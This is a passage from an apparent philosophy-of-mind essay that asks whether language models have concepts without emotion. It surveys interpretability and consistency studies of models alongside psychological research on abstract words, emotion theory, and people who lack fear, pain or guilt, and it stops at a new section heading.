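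Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because 6 + 9 does. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The skeptic is right that this explanation is a trace of how people describe addition, but the method Claude used is not, since it differs from the one people usually teach.

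Claude also uses part of this method when nobody has asked it for a sum. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 became active when Claude was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

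These counterexamples all come from games and arithmetic, where a network can learn a structure that its training data never describes. But a text-only model could learn about grief only from what people have written, and so far the skeptic's account may fit that concept much better.

### What the findings mean for the four views

The inferential view gains the most support. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that models have beliefs about tokens at most is hard to reconcile with a state for BOOK that works in languages with different tokens, or with a step that represents Texas when no token for Texas appears in the prompt or the answer. They can still say that these states aren't about anything, but they have to argue this from grounding rather than from how models process text. Brandom's version receives less support than Piantadosi and Hill's, because Claude's account of its addition doesn't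 describe how it got the answer. A model's ability to give reasons may therefore be separate from the processes that reasons are supposed to explain.

The results give mixed support to theories of grounding. The interventions are direct evidence that models use the information in their internal states, as Coelho Mollo and Millière require. But they also hold that a state gets its function from the model's training history, which the experiments didn't examine. Harnad could accept every result and still deny that a text-only model's state for MOON is connected to the moon in the right way, because the experiments altered only relations inside the model.

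The findings barely affect the view that understanding requires something at stake. Nobody measured whether anything mattered to Claude, and Lemelin holds that a system without care could produce the same answers by exercising a different capacity. But the findings do make it harder to claim that this capacity involves no concepts. Claude gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin without any evident contribution from care, so a defender of this view has to explain what care would add.

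The evidence fits well with the view that the answer depends on the concept and the definition. Shea's narrow definition requires representations that combine freely, and Claude's features for opposites, SMALL and HOT come close to meeting it. However, the best evidence concerns objects, places, sizes and numbers, and none of these experiments examined GRIEF or WRONG. Researchers could use the same methods to look for an internal state that represents grief. Finding one would be evidence that a model has some concept of grief, but it would not show that the model feels grief.

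## Whether language models use concepts consistently

A person who has the concept PRIME NUMBER can usually say what a prime is, recognize that 97 is one, draw conclusions from this, and accept correction after mistaking 91 for a prime. In people these abilities normally occur together, presumably because they all depend on the same concept, but a language model might have some of them without the others. If a model is a mix of precise and crude mechanisms, as Beckmann and Queloz think, one mechanism might supply the definition of a prime while another determines which numbers the model classifies as prime.

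### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A teacher who hears a student define a haiku correctly doesn't need to watch the student sort every poem ever written. According to Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in defining haikus, writing them and judging them. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. Such a set of questions, S, is a "keystone" if the following holds for every human interpretation f:

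if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

An interpretation labels each use of the concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. The guarantee covers only human interpretations, so a language model that misunderstood haikus in a way no person does could answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which are facades with no houses behind them.

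In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write lines in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it said they didn't. A person who knew the scheme and could tell that the words didn't rhyme would have chosen different ones.

To find out how common this is, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the tasks that required writing or editing an example. They were also wrong a little over a quarter of the time when they had to say whether something was an example. The researchers report this last result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, where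 1 is no better than guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong.

The results establish that a correct definition is weak evidence that these models can use a concept. They are less convincing evidence that people are different, because Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples rather than people's scores to support the claim that people wouldn't fail in these ways. Some tasks were also hard. One required models to spot psychological biases in strangers' Reddit posts, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss some cases of it.

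In a broader test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, since the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both, but then marked this answer wrong. Claude had solved the harder problem and made its mistake when grading, so "facade" isn't a good description of this case.

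### Whether models agree with themselves

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied this kind of disagreement in ten models, mostly newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 491 concepts. Each model produced something meant to meet a condition, then judged whether it did. The table gives the average agreement for some of the tests, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

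| What the model had to produce and then judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A list of attributes that don't fit the concept | 0.91 |
| A valid example of the concept | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A list of valid examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with a wrong reason | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete reason | −0.08 |

Models mostly gave consistent answers about single examples. They did no better than chance on incomplete reasons, but "incomplete" is vague, and a person might also judge the same reason complete on one day and incomplete on another. Vagueness may explain other failures too. Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line at a soccer stadium as an example with several attributes, including strategic importance, but later answered that the line did not have all of them.

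Random errors can't explain most of the disagreement. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 92% of the runs gave the most common result for that test. Disagreement this consistent suggests that a model applies one standard when it produces something and another when it judges it.

A model can use a concept consistently and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested models on a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for differences in medical knowledge. One possible reason, which the study couldn't fully rule out, is that a model inclined to approve whatever it sees would often give consistent answers and also accept bad advice. The link held only between models. Within a single model, being more consistent about a medical concept didn't predict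 more mistakes about it.

Burge's patient consistently but wrongly thinks that arthritis can spread to his thigh, and most philosophers still credit him with the concept ARTHRITIS. So in deciding whether a thinker has a concept at all, consistent use, even if mistaken, may matter more than occasional correct use.

Models can also be better at judging items than at listing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at judging whether items were acceptable, but did worse when they had to list the acceptable items. On the simplest task the gap was 26 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus, and both had a large gap on computer code. People have a similar gap, since most can recognize far more capital cities than they can list.

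### Bears, airplanes and penguins

"Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" are both true in general, but only the first seems true because of what airplanes are. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) asked 84 people to rate such statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). Beginning the statement with "Because they are airplanes" lowered the average rating from 2.9 to 2.6 for having wings and from 1.8 to 0.6 for carrying passengers.

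The two sentences have the same grammar, and the psychologist Sandeep Prasada has argued that nobody could learn the difference from associations between words. Results from six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, support this argument. Their vectors for "airplanes" and "wings" were closer than those for "airplanes" and "passengers", but this kind of difference largely disappeared once Hu and colleagues allowed for how common each property is. GPT-3.5 barely made the distinction, but GPT-4, the newest model in the study, made it clearly. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings but compared vectors for the older models, so this difference in method may account for some of the improvement. Still, GPT-4's success is strong evidence that a system can learn the distinction without ever seeing an airplane.

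Children as young as four are very willing to conclude that a particular bear has an unfamiliar property if they hear that "all bears" have it. They are less willing if they hear that "bears" have it, and least willing if they hear that "some bears" do. In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment with models that accept images, using invented properties such as being "daxable".

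Padmanabhan and colleagues first checked that the models understood "all" and "some", and many didn't. Several tended to answer "no" when asked whether all the blocks on a table were red, even when they were. Only two small models, both versions of Qwen3-VL, passed all the preliminary tests, and both then showed the children's pattern. In the middle layers of the larger one, the internal states for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears", and the states for "certain bears" were close to those for "some bears". The model had therefore grouped the sentences by what follows from them rather than by their wording. But the researchers didn't alter these states, so it is unclear whether the model uses them to reach its answers.

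General statements like "birds fly" also allow exceptions. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies, but should take this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of such reasoning. Several leading models did well on many of them, but most models either took "birds fly" to mean that all birds fly or confused what probably follows with what must follow. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the answers against experts' judgments, which ordinary people don't always share. For example, experts hold that a three-legged dog is still presumably hairy, but people often hesitate to apply one general rule to something that breaks another.

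These are tests of inferential role, and the two Qwen models and GPT-4 pass theirs. Language models fail at other inferences in ways that are harder to excuse. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. For example, a model may correctly name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when given the mother's name.

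### Repairing a definition

Philosophers test a definition by looking for counterexamples, then revise it to handle them. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models repeat this process for 20 concepts. One starting definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who isn't having fun but is still playing a game, and all five human judges accepted it. After a revision, its counterexample was children's make-believe, as a game without fixed rules, which four of the five judges rejected.

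The early counterexamples exposed real flaws in the definitions, but few of the later ones did. When Opus played against itself, it rated 69% of the first counterexamples as valid, but only 17% to 30% of those from the last five of ten rounds. These figures are probably too high, because Opus accepted 60% of a sample of 60 counterexamples, while the human judges accepted only 32%. In longer games between three different models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 and became mostly lists of special cases, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after two rounds.

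These results do not show that the models lack the concept GAME. Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, and people use the concept every day without being able to define it. The judges, who were the two authors and three graduate students in philosophy, also agreed only slightly to moderately about which counterexamples worked.

The changes to EXPERT are more troubling. The condition that an expert must understand principles, and not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times in each game. In half of the games, however, each copy of the model was given only the current definition, so it had no record that an earlier copy had dropped the condition.

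### The Riemann hypothesis and the coffee mugs

Mathematics provides the best evidence that models can keep a concept steady through long reasoning. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent programs checked the proof and two others confirmed that it proves the right statement.

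Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude couldn't have memorized a proof. The proof also couldn't have passed these checks if "prime" meant one thing in one step and something else in the next. This consistency is partly due to Lean, which rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the finished proof doesn't show how many inconsistent attempts came before it. But Lean can only reject bad steps. Claude still had to propose good ones, and there are far too many possible steps to find them by chance.

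If having the concept PRIME NUMBER means being able to reason with it, it is hard to think of better evidence than this. Explaining the ideas is a separate achievement. Rubinstein, with help from Claude and other models, is still writing an account that people can follow, and the 265-page draft of November 22 does not prove thirteen of the statements it relies on.

Capable models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 of these questions, including how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%. Errors in visual perception, mostly about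 the positions and numbers of objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

Arithmetic partly explains a fall of this kind. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were spread at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, so most of its errors were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

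Those errors rarely extended to a whole group. Missing one question only weakly predicted missing its near-copies, and when one of the 12 best models made an error in a group, it usually missed just one of the four questions. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models missed the same version and hardly ever missed the other three. If they had lacked the spatial concept, they should have missed all four.

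The questions also make models look worse than they would on everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. People scored 91% on the original question from each group. In the larger pool these questions came from, people did worst on mathematics, logic and language, where models did best. Three out of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened.

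### Missing concepts, unstable concepts and slips

A system that uses a concept inconsistently may lack the concept, have an unstable version of it, or have it but slip in applying it. Each of these would produce a different pattern of errors.

A system that lacks a concept should fail nearly every new question that depends on it. Some small models failed in this way with the concept "all". But the leading models could answer at least one question in almost every group Kelly and colleagues tried, and they usually answered it correctly on most attempts.

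Slips should become rarer when a model reasons for longer. On mathematical and rule-following questions, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for answering a whole group of questions consistently from 55% to 97.5%, so most of its failures there were slips. On questions about images, the same change raised the score only from 67% to 70%. These failures are more like those of someone who has the concept FOUR but miscounts mugs because they aren't wearing their glasses.

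An unstable concept should produce disagreements that recur whenever the task changes in the same way. Mancoridis and Hitzig found many of these. Kelly and colleagues found a few. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail and either solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false assumption. When a model does this, part of its reasoning depends on the usual wording.

People are inconsistent too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people everyday problems, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali after he faces it and then turns right. Later in the session, it repeated the problems each person had got wrong, and their second answers matched their first only moderately well. Nobody concludes from this that they lack the concept LEFT, so having a concept can't require perfect consistency. That doesn't excuse every failure, however. A person who says that a rhyme scheme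 requires a rhyme, writes a line that doesn't rhyme and notices the problem will normally change the line. GPT-4o's failure to do so was more serious than losing track of Chicago's direction, because it had everything it needed to avoid the mistake.

The evidence best fits the view that leading models have many concepts in the sense that matters for reasoning, but that some of these concepts are less stable than an educated adult's. Their stability depends on the task as well as the concept.

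### Whether missing emotion explains any of the failures

If concepts depended on emotion, one would expect models to do worst with the concepts most closely tied to feeling. Most of the failures above involve other things, such as rhymes, cousins, computer code and the number of mugs in a picture. The way models process images obviously explains the failures with images.

The Counterexample Game included some concepts connected with feeling. In almost every game, the definition of FORGIVE kept the condition of giving up resentment. Definitions of EXPERT, which has little to do with emotion, were much less stable. Valid counterexamples were easy to find for FORGIVE and FRIEND, but equally easy for NEIGHBOR and WEED. The evidence is weak because there were only 20 concepts, but it gives no sign that models have special trouble with concepts connected with feeling.

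Tests of how models reason about other people's minds are more relevant to the question. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognize what someone knows or believes with how well they use this to predict and judge the person's behavior. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on use. For example, a model might say correctly that a shopper doesn't know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, but still predict that the shopper will put it back. The gap was small on another set of stories, and the researchers could close part of it, which suggests that the model often had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it. The gap therefore may not mean that something without a mental life has trouble seeing how beliefs lead to action.

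*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that models and people differ in the properties they associate with abstract concepts, and that giving models images as well as text doesn't remove the difference. The models' lack of emotion could contribute to this, as could their lack of a body or social life.

A defender of Haugeland could say that the models are inconsistent because they don't care about getting things right, not because they lack particular feelings. Someone who minded getting the rhyme wrong would have fixed it. This would explain inconsistency about any subject, including arithmetic. However, the models in Kelly and colleagues' tests became much more consistent at arithmetic when they reasoned for longer. If that amounts to caring more, a user can make a model care more by changing a setting, which isn't what Haugeland meant by care.

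A direct test would compare GRIEF with a concept that is about as abstract and as common in writing but has much less to do with feeling, such as INHERITANCE. Researchers could ask both models and people to define the two concepts, judge new cases and correct mistakes. If models did worse than people only on GRIEF, researchers would still need to check whether people write less precisely about grief than about inheritance.

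## Whether human concepts depend on feeling

People are the only beings that everyone agrees have concepts, and people also have feelings. The premise that conceptual thought requires an affective life generalizes from the human case. But people's concepts might depend on feeling in different ways, and three claims are easy to confuse:

- Emotion helps people acquire concepts.
- Emotion is part of the concepts people have.
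- Nobody could have any concept without emotion.

Only the last of these supports the premise. Many children learn to add on their fingers, but someone without hands can still learn to add. Most people's concept DOG includes the sound of barking, but a person born deaf can have the concept too.

### Abstract words and emotion

People normally recognize a concrete word like "basket" faster than an abstract word like "custom". One common explanation is that a concrete word calls up an image as well as other words. To test this, Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011), in *The representation of abstract words*, chose 40 concrete and 40 abstract words that people find equally easy to picture, and matched the two groups in length, familiarity and several other respects. Fifty-eight people saw the words mixed with invented ones and pressed a button to indicate whether each was real. If images explained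 the usual difference, it should have disappeared. Instead, people recognized the abstract words faster, taking 568 milliseconds on average compared with 590 for the concrete words.

Kousta and her co-authors traced the reversal to emotion. Abstract words such as "dignity" and "revenge" are more likely than concrete words to be pleasant or unpleasant, and people recognize emotional words faster than neutral ones. When the researchers tested about 700 words, all neutral, people recognized the abstract ones no faster than the concrete ones. In another experiment, with 471 words that ranged from very unpleasant to very pleasant, the abstract words had a speed advantage only when the analysis left out emotion ratings.

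They proposed that every concept combines what a person has learned from experience and from language. For concrete concepts, the experience is mostly of seeing, touching and moving, while for abstract ones it is more often emotional. Words for feelings may also teach small children that a word can name something nobody can see. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* gives the example of "love", which a child might first associate with the feeling of being cuddled.

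Recognizing "revenge" as a word requires much less than thinking about revenge, however, and other researchers looking for the same pattern have had mixed results. In *Differential emotional processing in concrete and abstract words*, Yao, Keitel and colleagues (2018) tested 127 people on 270 words. Emotional words had an advantage whether they were concrete or abstract, but it was larger for concrete words, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. The researchers also measured alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. If people understood abstract words through their feelings, alexithymia should have reduced the benefit of emotion for those words, but it made no significant difference. An earlier eye-tracking study by Sheikh and Titone did find that readers with more alexithymia gained less from positive words.

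Brain imaging has been similarly inconsistent. In 2014 Vigliocco and colleagues reported that emotional content affected activity in a region involved in emotion, the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, for abstract words but not for concrete ones. Later studies failed to find this difference, according to Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, which also reexamines the claim that abstract words are more emotional in the first place. That claim comes from fitting a curve to people's ratings of words:

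concreteness = a + b · valence + c · valence²

Valence runs from very unpleasant to very pleasant. If c, the coefficient on squared valence, is negative, the curve is an upside-down U, and words become more abstract toward both ends. Winter found this curve in English and in eight of ten other languages, all except Mandarin and Cantonese. But the effect is small. In the largest English set, c was −0.07, so a word two points from the peak on the nine-point valence scale would be 0.28 points less concrete than a word at the peak, on a five-point scale (0.07 × 2²). The curve accounted for 2.8% of the variation in concreteness.

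The result also depends on how researchers measure concreteness. When Winter used ratings of how strongly people experience something through their senses and movements, the curve inverted, and more emotional words were less abstract. Raters using the usual scale read that the meaning of an abstract word "depends on language", so the scale may partly measure reliance on language instead of distance from the senses.

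Emotion is very likely part of most people's concepts of LOVE and REVENGE, much as barking is part of DOG. But there is little reason to think emotion is part of abstract concepts in general, since TREND and CUSTOM are also abstract and hardly anyone has strong feelings about them.

### Learning words through feeling

Emotion may matter more when people first learn a concept. Ponari, Norbury and Vigliocco (2018), in *Acquisition of abstract concepts is influenced by emotional valence*, analyzed adults' estimates of the age at which they learned 13,266 words. By these estimates, abstract words make up less than 10% of a child's vocabulary before age four and more than 40% by age twelve. The estimated ages were also lower for emotional abstract words, both pleasant and unpleasant, than for neutral ones. Kousta and colleagues had found the same in a smaller set of words, where valence explained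 just under 8% of the variation in the age of learning for abstract words.

The researchers then tested children, who helped a cartoon alien learn English by telling it whether each word they heard was real or made up. Of the 51 children in the analysis, only the eight- and nine-year-olds recognized positive abstract words better than neutral ones, and no age group recognized negative words better than neutral ones. If emotion helps children start learning abstract words, the youngest should have benefited most. But the six- and seven-year-olds knew so few of the words that any benefit would have been hard to detect.

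Children may know positive words better partly because adults use them more. In a collection of speech addressed to small children, the researchers found that more than half of the 50 most frequent words were positive and none were negative. However, the analysis accounted for how often each word occurs on children's television.

Teaching children new words avoids some of these problems. In *The role of emotional valence in learning novel abstract concepts* (2020), the same three researchers taught unfamiliar abstract words to children aged seven to ten. Up to the age of eight or nine, the children learned words with emotional meanings better than neutral ones. It made no difference whether the teaching emphasized feelings or facts, which is surprising if children attach the words to feelings.

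*Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts* did find an effect of context. In its experiment, 120 children aged seven to eleven read 15 invented words in short stories, and later recognized the new adjectives more accurately if the stories had been emotional rather than neutral. The odds ratios were 1.39 to 1.60, so if half of the children recognized an adjective after neutral stories, about 58% to 62% would recognize it after emotional ones.

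The main rival view is that children learn abstract words mostly from language. Ponari, Frazier Norbury and colleagues (2018) tested this with children who have developmental language disorder and so learn less from language than other children. If the view is right, these children should have particular trouble with abstract words. They did worse than other children overall, but abstract words were not disproportionately hard for them. This result is compatible with emotion helping children learn abstract words, but it is not direct evidence that it does.

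These experiments make it fairly likely that emotion helps children learn some abstract words. But even children don't seem to need it, because the ten- and eleven-year-olds who helped the alien had caught up on the neutral words, which emotion couldn't help them learn, and knew them about as well as the emotional ones.

### Concepts that regulate the body

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett sees a much deeper connection between concepts and the body. Her theory, set out in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), starts from the brain's task of keeping the body supplied with energy, water and oxygen. Preparing for a need is more efficient than waiting for it. When someone stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to adjust immediately or they may faint. Preparing requires prediction, and the brain predicts from past experience. Since no experience repeats exactly, the brain groups experiences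 that were alike in a way that matters for the present purpose. Barrett calls these groupings concepts. On her account, affect, the feeling of being pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up, is always present because it reflects the state of the body that the brain is regulating.

Barrett illustrates the theory with a date she once went on. Her face flushed and her stomach fluttered because she had the flu, but she concluded that she was attracted to the man. According to the theory, she really did feel attraction during the date, because her brain used the concept of attraction to make sense of these sensations. She could have experienced the same sensations as illness if her brain had used a different concept.

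An emotion such as anger or fear is thus partly the product of a concept. *The role of language in emotion*, which defends a closely related theory, adds that instances of anger vary so much that the word "anger" is the "glue" that holds them together. In 2014 Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues tested this by asking three people who had lost much of their conceptual knowledge to semantic dementia to each sort photographs of faces by emotion. The patients mostly sorted the faces into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral piles, rather than separate piles for anger, fear, disgust and sadness.

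The patients had lost concepts, and their grasp of specific emotions suffered, though they kept a basic sensitivity to affect. This is close to the reverse of the argument about language models, which holds that a system without emotions can't have concepts. If Barrett is right that people need concepts to have emotions like grief, then people must be able to have some concepts without those emotions.

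The theory still seems to count against language models, because they have no body to regulate. But like Damasio's account of feelings, it describes living beings, and that doesn't settle what else could have concepts. Barrett could reply that human concepts serve the body even when someone is thinking about prime numbers. That may be true, since thinking takes energy and a person who thinks well may live longer, but it doesn't explain what a system would lack if it grouped the same numbers together and drew the same conclusions about them.

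People's use of the body in thinking also seems partly optional. In *Moving Thoughts*, Winkielman, Davis and Coulson argue that emotion concepts are a prime example of thinking that involves the body, but conclude that people draw on bodily systems flexibly, depending on the context. Fuchs, who traces concepts to bodily experience, reports evidence that people with damage to the motor cortex can still understand action verbs.

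### People who lack a sense or an emotion

Studying people who lack a feeling is a better test of whether a concept requires it. The closest comparison for LAVENDER is with people who lack a sense. The philosopher John Locke thought that someone born blind could have no idea of color. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 study in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colors of objects. The blind participants agreed with one another less than the sighted participants did about what color something usually is, but they did just as well at judging how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same color. Both groups judged that two fire trucks probably match and two pairs of pants may not, and explained this by what people want from each.

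Some of the blind participants thought that polar bears were black, and explained that black absorbs heat in a cold climate. They were wrong about how the bears look, but they reasoned sensibly about the effects of color. They lacked particular facts and the ability to recognize colors by sight, though they could still feel warmth and had years of practice in handling objects.

The best-known person who lacks an emotion is S.M., an American woman whose rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure on each side of the brain that is important for fear. In 2011, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues described how they tried to frighten her. S.M. had always told them she hated snakes and spiders, but in a pet shop she held a snake with evident curiosity and kept asking to touch more dangerous ones. She laughed as she walked through a haunted house, and frightened one of the actors by poking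 him in the head. She reported almost no fear at any point.

S.M. uses the word "fear" correctly and can say what sorts of situations frighten people, but she has trouble with some specific tasks. When researchers asked her to draw faces showing various emotions, she drew most of them well but said she didn't know what a frightened face looked like. She also has trouble recognizing fear in photographs. Adolphs and colleagues found in 2005 that this was largely because she didn't look at people's eyes. When they told her to look at the eyes, she did as well as anyone else. In a 1999 study, she correctly judged that fear is unpleasant but underestimated how arousing it is, even when judging words and sentences rather than faces.

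S.M. has a concept of fear by most of the tests philosophers propose, but she isn't a clear example of a person who has never felt it. She remembers being afraid as a child, before the disease damaged her brain, so she may have acquired the concept in the usual way. And in 2013 Feinstein and colleagues found that she panicked when she breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, so her brain can evidently still produce fear, even though snakes don't frighten her.

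People with congenital insensitivity to pain are a better comparison in this respect, because most of them have never felt pain from an injury. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) asked a group of them about other people's pain. They rated written descriptions of painful events much as other people did, and were about as good at seeing pain in faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries that didn't show the victim's face or include any cries, they rated the injuries as less painful on average than other people did, and their ratings varied more.

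Among patients who couldn't feel pain, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher ratings of other people's pain. People who could feel pain showed no such relationship. The patients seem to have used other feelings to make up for the one they lacked, which a thinker without any feelings couldn't do. But they needed this help most with silent videos. They had no special difficulty with written descriptions, which are the format closest to what a language model works with.

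People with psychopathy feel unusually little guilt or sympathy, so if the concept WRONG depends on feeling, as sentimentalists hold, they should have trouble making moral judgments. Most people, including small children, distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair (1995) compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that the psychopathic group didn't draw this distinction. They were also much less likely to explain that an act was wrong because it hurt somebody.

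Surprisingly, the psychopathic offenders were too strict, saying that breaking conventions would be wrong even if the rules allowed it. They may have been trying to convince the researcher that they had reformed. To prevent offenders from simply condemning everything, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 of them a mixed list of acts and told them how many of the acts most people consider morally wrong. Offenders with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at identifying the moral wrongs, although some individual traits that make up the score did predict performance, as did intelligence.

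This result is less of a problem for sentimentalism than it seems. An offender could pass the test by knowing what other people condemn, without condemning it himself. Psychopathic offenders also have emotions. Many get angry easily, and they want things badly enough to commit crimes for them.

In all four groups, people can use the concept in reasoning and apply it to situations described to them. They mostly have trouble recognizing examples for themselves and judging how intense an experience is. This evidence counts against the view that people must have a feeling to have the concept of it. It can't rule out the view that concepts require some feeling or other, because everyone in these studies had many other feelings. S.M., for example, can be sad and angry, and knows from those emotions what an unpleasant feeling is like.

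No known person has lived entirely without affect, so researchers can't test whether someone like that would have concepts. Even if they found such a person, he or she might not care enough to try on a test, and poor answers could reflect a lack of motivation rather than a lack of concepts. Without such cases, human evidence gives little support to the claim that every concept requires feeling. People who have concepts have feelings, but they also have brains, bodies and childhoods, and we can't tell from people alone which of these a different kind of thinker could do without.

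### How much text carries about feeling

A person who lacks a feeling can learn about it from others, mainly through language. Language models learn from so much text that, by one estimate, a person would need 20,000 years to read what GPT-3 was trained on. Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, measured what models had learned from such text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words, using the instructions that human volunteers had received in earlier studies. Some ratings concerned emotion, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience what a word refers to with each sense, or through movements of each part of the body.

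The table gives correlations between the models' average ratings and people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| What the ratings measured | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant or unpleasant | Over 0.90 | Over 0.90 |
| How easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How strongly people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much it involves the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median for emotion, imagery and similar qualities | 0.64 | 0.77 |
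| Median for the senses and movement | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The models' emotional ratings were among their strongest. One would expect them to be among the weakest if a lack of emotion impaired concepts in the way that a lack of sight impairs the concept RED. The models may have seen some of the human ratings during training, since researchers publish them, but this wouldn't explain why the models did so much better on pleasantness than on feet and legs. A more likely explanation is that people constantly write about what they like and dislike but rarely mention which muscles they use.

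GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on qualities closely related to sight. This suggests that training on images helped, although GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The final version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, also tested Google models and again found that models matched people better on non-sensory qualities than on sensory ones, and matched them worst on movement. These models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do. They are still good evidence of what text contains, because a model can't extract information that isn't in the text.

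De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues (2021), by contrast, concluded that language alone doesn't fully capture what words mean to people. They used word vectors from older models, similar to FastText, to predict which words people would judge to be related. Adding people's ratings of emotion to the vectors made the predictions more accurate for both abstract and concrete words, as did adding information from images. The improvement was smaller when the vectors were built from word associations, the words people say first come to mind when they see another word, such as "cat" for "dog". This is apparently because word associations already reflect feelings and appearances that ordinary text leaves out.

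But the emotional information they added was a set of ratings, and GPT-3.5 could later produce very similar ratings from text. Some of what the older models lacked may therefore have been present in the text in a form those models couldn't use. Winter cites Lenci and colleagues, who estimated how emotional Italian words are from the words that occur near them. These estimates strongly predicted how abstract people considered the words. Winter suspects that the whole connection between abstract words and emotion may come from language, in which case a language model could learn it without feeling anything.

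Ratings measure only a small part of knowing what an emotion is like. Someone could rate "grief" as extremely unpleasant without knowing how it differs from seasickness. But ratings allow a rough comparison between language models and S.M., who knew that fear was unpleasant but underestimated how arousing it is. Across thousands of words, the arousal ratings from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched individual people's ratings at least as closely as those people's ratings matched one another. The models learned about arousal from what people had written, which suggests that S.M.'s mistake was not an inevitable result of her lack of fear.

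## Whether language models are in fact without emotional states

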